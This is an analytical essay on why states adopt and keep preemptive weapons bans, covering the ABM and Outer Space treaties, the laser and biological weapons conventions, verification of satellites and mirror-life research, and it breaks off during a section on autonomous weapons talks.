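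The clause left it unclear what a government could do before those discussions. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence programme that included research on lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. The next day the arms control adviser Paul Nitze wrote to him in protest. Nitze's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* pointed out that the government had always told Congress and its allies that Article V applied to missile defences whether or not they used new physical principles.

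The two readings lead to different rules for a laser in orbit. On the narrow reading, the words "currently consisting of" only introduce the examples of 1972, so the laser is an ABM system and Article V bans testing it in space. Statement D applies to lasers at fixed sites on the ground, which a government may develop and test but may not deploy until both sides have agreed on limits. On the broad reading, Article II covers only the three listed components, so Article V does not apply to the laser. A government may test it anywhere and needs the other side's agreement only to deploy it.

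The CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), which calls SDI vital to national survival, makes the best textual argument for the broad reading, which is that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future systems. This argument has some force, because lawyers usually assume that every clause has an effect. But Statement D begins by giving its purpose, which is to ensure that the parties keep their promise not to deploy forbidden systems, and that would be a strange place to permit testing new ones. The Soviet government also rejected the broad reading. According to an American official's summary in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, it held that Statement D prohibits deploying new kinds of system and cannot authorise them. The narrow reading is stronger overall, especially given what the US government had told Congress.

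Once the broad reading was available, some officials tried to fit ordinary equipment into it. A memorandum in the State Department's published records describes a proposal to treat a launcher as a new kind of component because it carried a new kind of sensor. The memorandum calls this argument weak, since putting the sensor on the launcher was "merely a convenience". Some officials therefore suggested a reading "broader than the broad interpretation".

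The administration declared the broad reading correct but kept SDI's tests within the narrow one, a restraint that the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* urged it to drop. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. It left because it wanted a nationwide defence using interceptor missiles, the technology of 1972, which the treaty clearly prohibited on either reading of the disputed clause.

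### Consent and loopholes

Narrow wording helped win over the governments most able to build the weapon. In January 1995 the American delegate Michael Matheson opposed any protocol on blinding lasers because, Arkin reports, he thought the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed the humanitarian benefits. Nine months later his government accepted a text based on the Pentagon's own wording. ENMOD's thresholds served the same purpose by protecting tactical rainmaking, as did Oviedo's test of aim by protecting cancer treatment. The broad drafts on cloning, by contrast, never became a treaty.

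The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial exception, because its wording is very broad and nearly every state has joined it. It exempts peaceful purposes, so vaccine makers have no reason to oppose it. But inspectors can only infer a purpose from indirect signs, such as a laboratory's size and secrecy, whereas they can weigh a bullet or track a satellite.

These approaches also fail in different ways. A company can openly and lawfully get around a design test by giving its laser a different main target. A government that wants germ weapons has to break the law and lie about what its laboratories are for. The lie may be hard to disprove, but the government's own scientists may one day expose it.

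## Why do states comply when nobody checks?

Most preemptive bans give their parties no way to check on one another. Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons, provides for no inspections, reports or complaints. The Outer Space Treaty allows visits to bases on the Moon but not to satellites. Porteous (2025) adds in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that the treaty's clause on observing launches depends on voluntary agreements between states. Cardellini Leipertz writes in *Passing Through or Power Play* that there is no agreed standard of proof for deciding whether a satellite carries a bomb.

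ENMOD provides slightly more ways to check compliance. Besides complaining to the Security Council, a party can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, which may establish facts but may not vote on matters of substance. No party is known to have used either procedure. The main exception to this lack of checking is Antarctica, where inspectors do visit.

Compliance has nonetheless been good. There are at least six possible reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

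| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| No wish for the technology | States outside the treaty hold back too, and restraint weakens once the technology becomes useful |
| Fear that an enemy will reply in kind | States use the weapon against enemies who cannot reply |
| Detection by satellites and other intelligence | States obey rules about large, visible things and break rules about small, hidden ones |
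| Legal review inside the military | Lawyers stop or change a design before outsiders hear of it |
| Criminal law at home | Individuals and companies hold back, and courts punish those who do not |
| Reputation | Governments hide violations and deny them when accused |

Lack of interest is a strong candidate explanation for why states comply with the bans on seabed missiles and man-made earthquakes. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, reports that many scholars explain the Outer Space Treaty the same way, believing that states would never have signed it if weapons in space had been practical.

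The best evidence that states comply out of fear of retaliation comes from poison gas. Britain and Germany both held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them in battle against each other. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the 1925 protocol against its use, and Ethiopia had no gas to use in return. Fear of retaliation is less help to a preemptive ban, because an enemy that has never built the weapon cannot immediately respond with it.

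Legal review is harder to judge because armies keep most of it secret. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would be lawful, and the United States does so as a matter of policy. But lawyers can only apply existing rules, and American Army lawyers had judged blinding lasers lawful before the Pentagon's leaders gave up the weapons. Reviews probably help keep a ban in force once a government has accepted it.

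Criminal law affects individuals, as He Jiankui's imprisonment shows. In *Constant Vigilance*, Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill (2023) count national laws and their enforcement among the signs that a state is keeping its promises about space, but warn that these signs are not conclusive. Such evidence is least useful when the government itself is the offender.

Governments may publicly support a rule just to appear to respect it, so private records are better evidence of whether a promise constrains them. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records a top-secret meeting in 1963. General Hamlett said the military chiefs had wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. But he accepted that using this right would mean withdrawing from the planned arrangement, even though Secretary of State Rusk had just pointed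 out that a UN resolution would not be binding. The officials were already treating the promise as a limit on their plans before they had made it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best-documented case of a ban failing for lack of inspection, though it was not preemptive. Its parties agreed to consult one another about suspicions and could complain to the Security Council. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear forces, so it lost nothing by signing.

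The Soviet Union signed too, then expanded a programme it had begun in the 1920s. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant germs. By some estimates the whole programme employed 60,000 people at its height. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

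Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*), but biology is an extreme case. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and satellite images cannot show what is in them.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and gave the same answer when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. The convention gave the United States no right to send inspectors. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

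The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, took a team to the city in 1992. The team found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on 2 April 1979, and that livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. That pattern was consistent with spores carried on the wind, not with bad meat. Alibek said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

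Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an offensive programme and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he banned the programme by decree. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but disputes over access ended the visits within a few years. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the other two.

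Few of the six causes could have restrained the Soviet leaders. They wanted the weapons and had no American germ weapons to fear. Satellites could not expose them, and no Soviet prosecutor would charge scientists for following state orders. They did care about their reputation, but they protected it with secrecy, and concern for reputation prevents violations only if a government expects someone to find out.

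The lack of inspection also hurt the United States, which complied but for nearly twenty years had no convincing way to show it. Alibek said he had believed that the United States was secretly running its own programme, and changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Governments often have a good reason to refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that any agreement must let each side see enough of what the other is doing to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that it threatens the other's security. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it, and if they learn too much, their government may gain more by using that information than by keeping the agreement.

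An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Countries A and B are dividing something worth 100 points. Without an agreement they enter an arms race, which wastes 20 points and leaves each with 40. B could secretly try to build a new weapon. The attempt would use up 5 points and have a 50 per cent chance of giving B 80 points. A can offer B up to 60 points not to try, because A can get 40 from an arms race.

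Suppose A's satellites and spies would notice a failed attempt 20 per cent of the time. If A notices, the arms race begins and B gets 40. If not, the agreement continues and B gets 60. The value of cheating to B is therefore:

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60) − 5 = 63

B does better by cheating than by accepting 60, so A will not make the agreement. If A could detect 50 per cent of failed attempts, cheating would be worth exactly 60. If inspectors detected 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 57, and B would comply.

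But the inspectors may also learn where B's forces are. If this raises what A could get from an attack or an arms race from 40 points to 50, A will not accept less than 50 under the agreement. B can expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 55. Together they now want at least 105 points, and there are only 100 to divide. They end up in an arms race that leaves both worse off than an agreement would have. If the inspectors' discoveries had raised A's prospects only to 42, B could have received 58 and the agreement would have survived. (The full model also gives less weight to future gains, which this example ignores.)

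Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore predicts agreements without inspectors where a country's own intelligence is good enough, agreements with inspectors where inspection is necessary and fairly safe, and no agreement where inspection is necessary but dangerous. They find all three outcomes in the historical record. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would discover how little war material it had.

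After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but it was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the searches, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had no such weapons by then.

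Better inspection methods can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American negotiators stopped demanding inspections anywhere at any time and instead proposed a sensor at one missile factory. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

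The problem also affected attempts to repair the germ weapons ban. In a history cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that in 1991, after learning about the huge Soviet programme, the United States passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia, mainly to protect its own biological defence research. In 2001 it also rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, partly for the same reason.

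The theory explains the convention's lack of inspectors better than its existence. Neither side's intelligence could reliably detect a germ weapons programme, so according to the theory there should have been no agreement. There probably was one because the United States had already decided to give up the weapons and would have done so whether or not the Soviet Union complied.

Coe and Vaynman also assume a state that would arm without an agreement. They set aside the case where it would not arm as uninteresting, but that case probably fits several preemptive bans. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* helps explain why governments would write down a restraint they already practise. When political upheaval makes another country less predictable, a formal agreement with light monitoring offers some reassurance and imposes little burden.

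### Why the United States accepted an unverified ban in 1963

The ban on bombs in orbit fits the theory well. In May 1962 President Kennedy ordered a review of the American position on space talks and told officials to avoid "compromising highly classified programs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memorandums*. He was thinking of spy satellites. The agency that ran them was itself secret until 1992. If American inspectors could examine Soviet satellites before launch, Soviet inspectors would expect to examine American ones.

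The review committee also found that the United States had no way to detect a warhead in orbit, and it unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose a separate ban. According to Porteous, Kennedy rejected the advice in July and asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case. By October he had approved a new recommendation, according to a memorandum from his aide Carl Kaysen.

The Soviet government was just as wary of inspection, as the diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff in September 1963. Garthoff assured him that the United States would not ask for inspections, and the Soviet foreign minister made his public offer soon afterwards.

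At the October meeting, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained why the lack of inspection was tolerable. The planned arrangement assumed few objects in orbit, and 100 to 500 would be reason to worry. The United States could count the satellites needed for an attack on the ground without knowing what was inside each one. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, still wanted a chance to review the arrangement and withdraw from it.

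Wiesner's check no longer works because thousands of satellites are now in orbit, and a weapon like the reported Sputnik-S would need only one more. The Pentagon once planned a spacecraft that could approach other satellites, and considered fitting it with a detector for nuclear material. It cut the project's funding during the Vietnam War, before any test flights.

### How to find a warhead in a satellite

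The uranium and plutonium in a warhead emit only a few neutrons and gamma rays. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes a Cold War experiment in which a Soviet device detected neutrons from a cruise missile's warhead 76 metres away. An inspector in orbit would normally have to stay much farther away, and natural radiation could easily hide such a faint signal.

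*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) proposes using some of that natural radiation, the fast protons in the Earth's inner radiation belt. When one hits a uranium nucleus, it knocks out neutrons, a process called spallation. A thermonuclear bomb has a heavy uranium case, so a satellite carrying one through the belt would give off far more neutrons than an ordinary satellite. Nature Asia (2026) reports that, by Danagoulian's calculation, a detector on a small satellite built from commercial parts could identify the bomb from 4 kilometres away after about a week.

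Nobody has yet tested this method in space. Distance severely limits it, because at 8 kilometres only a quarter as many neutrons would reach the detector. If background radiation is the main difficulty, detecting them would take about sixteen times as long, or nearly four months. The method also works only if the target passes through the belt. Kosmos-2553, the satellite that worried American officials in 2024, is in a suitable orbit, but Russia could put a weapon in a different one.

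Other methods need more cooperation. X-raying a satellite takes two inspecting spacecraft, one on each side, and all three must stay aligned, whereas a gamma-ray detector needs only one spacecraft and no help from the target's owner. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes another method, in which inspectors direct radiation at an object and measure what comes back. A government might easily mistake this for an attack if it had not agreed to the inspection beforehand.

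Porteous's claim that the remaining obstacle is political rather than technical seems premature while the most promising long-range method exists only as a calculation. She is more persuasive about secrecy. The existence of spy satellites is no longer secret, and she proposes inspections that would confirm whether a warhead is present without revealing anything else about the satellite. A neutron detector several kilometres away might come close to doing this, much as the sensor at the missile factory did in 1987.

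### The 2026 proposals

In May 2026 the Secure World Foundation, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy brought officials and experts together in Geneva to discuss how to verify compliance with Article IV. Their joint report, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), advises against reopening the treaty. Few participants thought a formal inspection protocol was feasible. Participants preferred to build shared interpretations and habits of openness until these gained some legal weight.

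The most widely supported proposal was to combine tracking data from governments and companies and share it through a body such as the UN's space office. This would show where a satellite is and how it behaves, but not what it carries. The report suggests adding inspections at launch sites and radiation measurements in orbit, since no single method is likely to be enough.

Some participants doubted that anyone accused by the United States would accept a US-led check. They suggested giving neutral countries the data or technology to reach their own conclusions. This is probably the report's most useful idea, because Russia has already dismissed American intelligence about its satellites, and a measurement by a country outside the dispute would be harder to dismiss.

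The report also treats verification as a deterrent. A government that expects others to identify its weapon may decide not to launch it, particularly if those others have announced how they would respond. Participants also wanted to make the weapon less useful by protecting satellites against radiation and preparing to replace lost ones quickly. Some thought this protection had become cheaper, while others said commercial operators still could not afford it.

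The participants considered greater openness, including fuller registration of satellites, the easiest first step. Russia has since stopped registering its military satellites. Without Russian cooperation, the remaining option is to inspect a suspicious satellite without permission. On Danagoulian's figures, the inspecting spacecraft would have to spend about a week within a few kilometres of a Russian military satellite. The report warns that uninvited inspections could cause a confrontation.

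## What made these bans achievable?

States may agree to ban a weapon because they do not want it, which is often also why they keep the ban. Morton Royse, who published a study of aerial bombing in 1928, argued that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". If he was right, one could predict which weapons states would ban first by looking at which seemed least useful.

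The balloon ban fits Royse's rule, since most great powers abandoned the ban once aircraft looked promising. But Percy and Renic point out that the same prospect led Britain, the leading naval power, to support the ban after opposing it. States can therefore support banning a promising weapon if they expect to suffer from it. The rule also becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon is useless is that states agreed to ban it.

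### Explanations that go beyond usefulness

Watts agrees that effectiveness matters most, and measures it partly by whether a weapon reaches enemies that other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons reach soldiers in bunkers, and states have only limited their use near civilians, despite long campaigns against these weapons. Watts thinks states also resist banning weapons that they have already deployed widely or that threaten to upset the balance of power, as submarines did. They are more willing to ban weapons that the public abhors, or that cause wounds military doctors cannot treat in the usual way, as fragments that do not show up on X-rays do. Whether a weapon is new also matters, but newness has sometimes helped a ban and sometimes hindered one.

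The medical test predicts the ban on blinding lasers well, since surgeons can treat a bullet wound but not a burnt retina. It does not apply to missiles on the seabed or to cloned embryos. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh the weapon's own characteristics, which makes his theory hard to refute.

Scharre and Lamberth distinguish between whether states want a ban and whether they could make it work. How much they want it depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them find them too useful to give up. Whether a ban can work depends on how clear the rule is, whether forces can obey it in battle, whether states can see what others are doing, and how many states must agree.

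This theory, unlike Royse's rule, predicts that states will sometimes want a limit but find that they cannot keep it. The old rules of naval war required a submarine to let a merchant ship's crew reach safety before sinking the ship. The submarine had to surface to do this, where even a lightly armed ship could sink it, and navies abandoned the rule in both world wars. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a complete ban on a weapon usually works better than a rule allowing it in some circumstances. They also credit the laser ban's success partly to its narrow scope. These points are compatible because the laser protocol completely bans a small category of weapon.

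Percy and Renic pay more attention to moral shock. A new weapon has no victims to photograph, so campaigners have to create the shock by comparing it with something people already abhor, as the ICRC did when it linked lasers to gas. In their view, a ban is most likely when the weapon seems to have little use, campaigners have a good comparison, and the audience is ready to be shocked. The bombing of cities between the wars appalled many people, but governments fighting for survival or suppressing colonial revolts kept bombing. Renic also warned in a 2021 blog post that careless use of shock can undermine the rule that campaigners want.

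Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* draws on the work of political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who focus on what campaigners do. They compared the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines with a later one against autonomous weapons, looking at how campaigners described the problem, whom they recruited and where they sought negotiations. Their account implies that a good campaign can get a weapon banned even if it is useful.

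The landmine ban is the best evidence of what makes such bans achievable. In the early 1990s most armies considered mines lawful and indispensable. Campaigners publicised the injuries to civilians, commissioned or cited studies that disputed the mines' military value, and won the support of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) produced only a weak agreement, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and they had a treaty within 14 months.

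China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The campaign for it changed how many governments viewed mines. But as Royse would have expected, some changed their minds again when a neighbour threatened them. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

### Scoring the bans

The table rates each case as it stood during the negotiations. "Utility" means the expected military or civilian benefit to the user, and "narrow" means the ban does not restrict related activities.

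| Case and result | Utility | Substitutes | Revulsion | Capable actors | Great-power sponsor | Narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868: treaty | Low: ordinary bullets disable | Good: ordinary bullets | High: needlessly cruel wounds | Several armies | Yes: Russia | Yes: under 400 grammes |
| Balloon bombing, 1899: five-year treaty | Low: inaccurate | Good: artillery | Medium: risk to civilians | Several armies | Yes: Russia | No: covers future aircraft |
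| Gas shells, 1899: treaty | Unknown: untried | Good: explosive shells | Medium: resembles poison | Several industrial powers | Yes: Russia | Yes: "sole object" |
| Antarctica, 1959: treaty | Low: remote and costly | Good: bases elsewhere | Low: nobody harmed | Few: twelve states there | Yes: United States | Partly: all weapons, one region |
| Orbit, 1967: treaty | Low: poor accuracy, high cost | Good: missiles | Medium: fear of bombs overhead | Two superpowers | Yes: both | Yes: mass-destruction weapons only |
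| Seabed, 1971: treaty | Low: fixed targets | Good: submarines | Low: little public concern | Two superpowers | Yes: both | Yes: same weapons, outside 12 miles |
| ENMOD, 1977: treaty | Low: mostly impossible | Good: ordinary weapons | Medium: Vietnam | Few: costly research | Yes: both | Yes: harm threshold |
| Blinding lasers, 1995: treaty | Disputed: armies had orders planned | Good: rifles, dazzlers | High: fear of blindness | Few, but growing | Late: United States | Yes: design test |
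| Heritable editing, 1997: regional treaty | Low: no practical method | Partial: embryo testing | High: fear of designed people | None yet | No: Council of Europe led | Partly: spares other gene therapy |
| Cloning, 2005: declaration | Mixed: research valued, babies not | Partial: other stem cells | High: almost universal for babies | Few laboratories | Split: rival drafts | No: all human cloning |
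| Geoengineering, 2010: decision | Disputed: might cool quickly | Poor: emission cuts are slow | Medium: distrust of tampering | Several rich states | No: developing countries led | No: many techniques |
| Gene drives, 2018: decision | High: could curb malaria | Partial: nets and drugs | Medium: fear of uncontrolled spread | Few laboratories | No: governments divided | Yes: conditions on release |
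| Radiological weapons, 1979–92: no treaty | Low: slow and hard to handle | Good: ordinary bombs | Medium: radiation feared, no victims | Many: states with reactors | Yes: both superpowers | Yes, until others sought more |

Every worldwide treaty in the table eventually had a great power's support, and each left states another way to do much the same job as the banned technology. Moral revulsion is a poorer predictor of whether a ban succeeds. States banned missiles on the seabed though hardly anyone was outraged by them, while near-universal disgust at cloned babies produced no worldwide treaty. This suggests that shock isn't essential, although the laser ban would probably have failed without it. Superpowers can agree on a restraint for their own reasons, but Sweden and the ICRC, which sought the laser ban, had to persuade governments that had no such reasons.

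Thirteen cases are too few to show which of six conditions matters most, especially when several usually occur together. For example, a weapon with a good substitute is less useful, and a narrow ban more easily wins a great power's support. The cases are also not a random sample. Twelve are bans or declarations that governments adopted, and the thirteenth, the radiological treaty, was included because it failed. Many other proposals, like the 1899 one on automatic rifles, never got far enough to be remembered. The scores are also judgements made with hindsight, and knowing that a ban succeeded makes it tempting to score the weapon as useless.

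The theorists' evidence has similar problems. Percy and Renic studied only three early bans, and Rosert and Sauer compared only three campaigns. Watts used a longer list, as did Scharre and Lamberth, but most of their cases are weapons that armies had already used.

### The radiological weapons treaty

Low utility alone does not lead states to ban a weapon, as their long failure to ban radiological weapons shows. These weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A 1979 draft resolution at the United Nations described the harm as coming from radiation the material gives off as it decays. Highly radioactive material is dangerous to the people who load and carry it, and enemy soldiers may go on fighting for days unless the dose is enormous. The United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1985 reports that no such weapons were known to exist. Iraq tested radiological bombs in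 1987 and gave them up.

Malta raised the subject of radiological and laser weapons at the UN General Assembly in 1969, and the Netherlands then wrote two papers for the disarmament conference in Geneva. According to *New Types and Systems of WMD* (2023), a history by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the Netherlands concluded that radiological warfare did not seem to have much practical significance and that laser weapons did not yet need attention. The conference accepted these conclusions in 1970. Contrary to Royse's rule, a quarter of a century later states had banned blinding lasers, which by then had a manufacturer and buyers, but still had no treaty on radiological weapons, which had neither.

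The Soviet Union proposed a much wider treaty in 1975, against all new kinds of weapons of mass destruction. Western governments did not want to ban weapons that nobody could describe, but they would consider banning specific ones. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating on radiological weapons in 1977. In July 1979 they gave the Committee on Disarmament the main elements of a treaty against developing, producing, stockpiling or using such weapons.

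*Negotiating Draft Radiological Weapons Convention*, by Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke, finds that the two governments kept working together productively even after news broke of American plans for neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. Both hoped that success would help more ambitious arms talks. The treaty failed at the next stage, when other countries joined the negotiations.

Sweden objected in 1980 that the draft ignored the most realistic form of radiological warfare, an attack on a nuclear power station. A reactor contains far more radioactive material than an aircraft could carry. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 made the point more urgent, although that reactor was not yet running. Several governments wanted the treaty to prohibit such attacks. The United States and some of its allies thought that prohibition belonged in the laws of war, and the committee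 spent years arguing about whether to link the two subjects.

Non-aligned countries also objected to the draft's definition of a radiological weapon, which excluded nuclear explosives so that the treaty would not outlaw nuclear bombs. India and others thought this wording made nuclear weapons look legitimate, and wanted a commitment to nuclear disarmament in return. In the later debate over cloning, some governments likewise thought a narrow ban would excuse the thing they cared about more.

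The weapon's uselessness made these disputes harder to settle. No government expected to be attacked with radiological bombs, so countries lost almost nothing by holding out for something else they wanted. There was also no large public campaign to make delay embarrassing. The committee worked by consensus, and the talks faded out in 1992.

The seabed and ENMOD treaties also began as superpower drafts against weapons of little use, and governments objected to those too. The main difference may be that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva conference until 1978. The committee that replaced it had a rotating chair and gave other countries more influence. Relations between the superpowers also worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which made it harder for them to push a text through together.

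Low utility therefore explains why few governments oppose a ban much better than it explains why any would work to finish one. A treaty also needs supporters who want it enough to keep other disputes out of the negotiations. In the laser talks, the ICRC and Sweden kept pressing for a ban, and a tight timetable left little room for new demands.

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, now wants governments to reconsider a radiological ban, partly because of a reported nuclear warhead encased in cobalt. The explosion would make the cobalt radioactive and spread it over a wide area. The 1979 text would not have covered such a warhead because it is a nuclear explosive.

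### A ban on mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against making one.

Immune defences recognise many microbes by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect or digest it. The mirror bacterium would have trouble eating much of the food around it for the same reason, but some nutrients have no handedness. If it found enough of them, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

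Nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates that scientists might manage it in ten to 30 years. Some of the scientists who expect it to become possible are campaigning to ban or heavily restrict the research, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

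On 28 July 2026, the United States announced the policy described in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, the policy forbids federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work on mirror life. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Controls on privately funded work would need a new law from Congress. As of September, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, and scientists disagreed about whether governments should do so yet. No treaty negotiations are publicly known.

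Most of the conditions in the table favour a ban on mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would make a very poor weapon because its user could not control it, and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making one for hostile purposes. The convention does not prohibit peaceful research, but the likely benefits of that research come from mirror molecules, which could serve as longer-lasting medicines because the body's enzymes do not easily break them down. Chemists can already make many of these molecules without a living cell. No company sells mirror bacteria, and only a small number of laboratories have the relevant skills.

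Keeping a ban narrow is harder. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports wide agreement against creating mirror organisms but much more difficulty in deciding where research should stop. Ribosomes, for example, are the structures that assemble proteins in a cell. A mirror version could make useful drugs cheaply, but it would also be one of the main parts of a mirror bacterium. A ban on the finished organism alone would be easier to agree on, but it would let laboratories do most of the work needed to build one. Extending the ban to mirror ribosomes would give more warning but face more opposition.

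Mirror life could become tied to other disputes. The American policy, for example, covers it alongside experiments that make germs more transmissible, and some biologists fear that the policy's vague wording will discourage valuable work on infectious diseases. If a treaty combined these subjects, governments that wanted to protect ordinary disease research might oppose the whole text, as happened with cloning. Campaigners would do better to ask for a separate ban on mirror life.

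Even if states agreed to ban mirror bacteria, the ban would have to work better than most earlier ones. The laser protocol is useful although some countries have not joined it, but a single laboratory could create a mirror bacterium that escaped and spread everywhere. The few favourable scores are therefore better evidence of whether states could agree than of whether an agreement would be enough.

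### What campaigners can change

Campaigners have most control over the text and the argument for it. They can propose a narrow ban, keep it separate from other disputes, and find a comparison that makes an unfamiliar harm easy to imagine. For mirror life, the comparison might be invasive species, since people already know that an organism can spread quickly where nothing eats it. Campaigners can also recruit sympathetic governments and respected organisations. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, treats messages, partnerships and tactics as adaptable even when politics are unfavourable.

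States can accept a weaker agreement first and build on it. Project Ploughshares finds that less restrictive or less detailed agreements preceded all six of the disarmament treaties it examined. This is encouraging, but all six are successes, so they do not show how often a weak agreement is never followed by a stronger one. ENMOD, for example, has not led to a stronger agreement in nearly fifty years.

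Campaigners have less influence over how useful a technology seems to governments. They can commission studies, as the opponents of landmines did, but they cannot make a decisive weapon useless or invent a substitute for it on demand. They also have to wait for great powers to be on good enough terms to negotiate, as supporters of a ban on orbiting weapons did until 1963. Scientists determine how soon more countries acquire a technology, though funders can slow them down.

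Most governments accepted strong treaties against gas and landmines only after these weapons had injured enormous numbers of people. Waiting for a disaster would be too dangerous with mirror bacteria, because the first one might be impossible to contain. Opponents of mirror bacteria therefore have to persuade governments while the danger is still hypothetical. The campaign against laser weapons managed this, but it could point to weapons already on sale.

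## How far do these precedents carry over to AI?

In April 2013 a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. The campaigners cited the laser protocol as proof that states could ban a weapon before armies relied on it. The campaign is the closest test so far of whether the precedents apply to AI. It took the argument that had worked for lasers to the same forum, the CCW, but after 13 years there is still no treaty.

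### Why autonomous weapons are not like lasers

Autonomy is far more useful to an army than a blinding laser. A drone that a person steers by radio is lost when the enemy jams the signal, while one that finds its own targets can carry on. Software also reacts faster than people do, and it lets one soldier launch many drones at once. In September 2026 Russia told other CCW members that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm in war. It said it saw no convincing argument for preventive bans (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

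Autonomy is also harder to define than a blinding laser, because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon rather than a distinct device. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That arguably covers the automatic guns that warships have used against incoming missiles since about 1980. Hardly anyone wants to ban those guns, so a ban on everything in the definition would have little chance of passing.

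Many governments favour banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a ban on those that are unpredictable and those designed or used to attack people. This is close to the narrow approach that worked for blinding lasers. The words "or used" would avoid a weakness of the laser protocol, which does not clearly stop a gunner from blinding someone with a laser rangefinder.

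### The talks and the November 2026 conference

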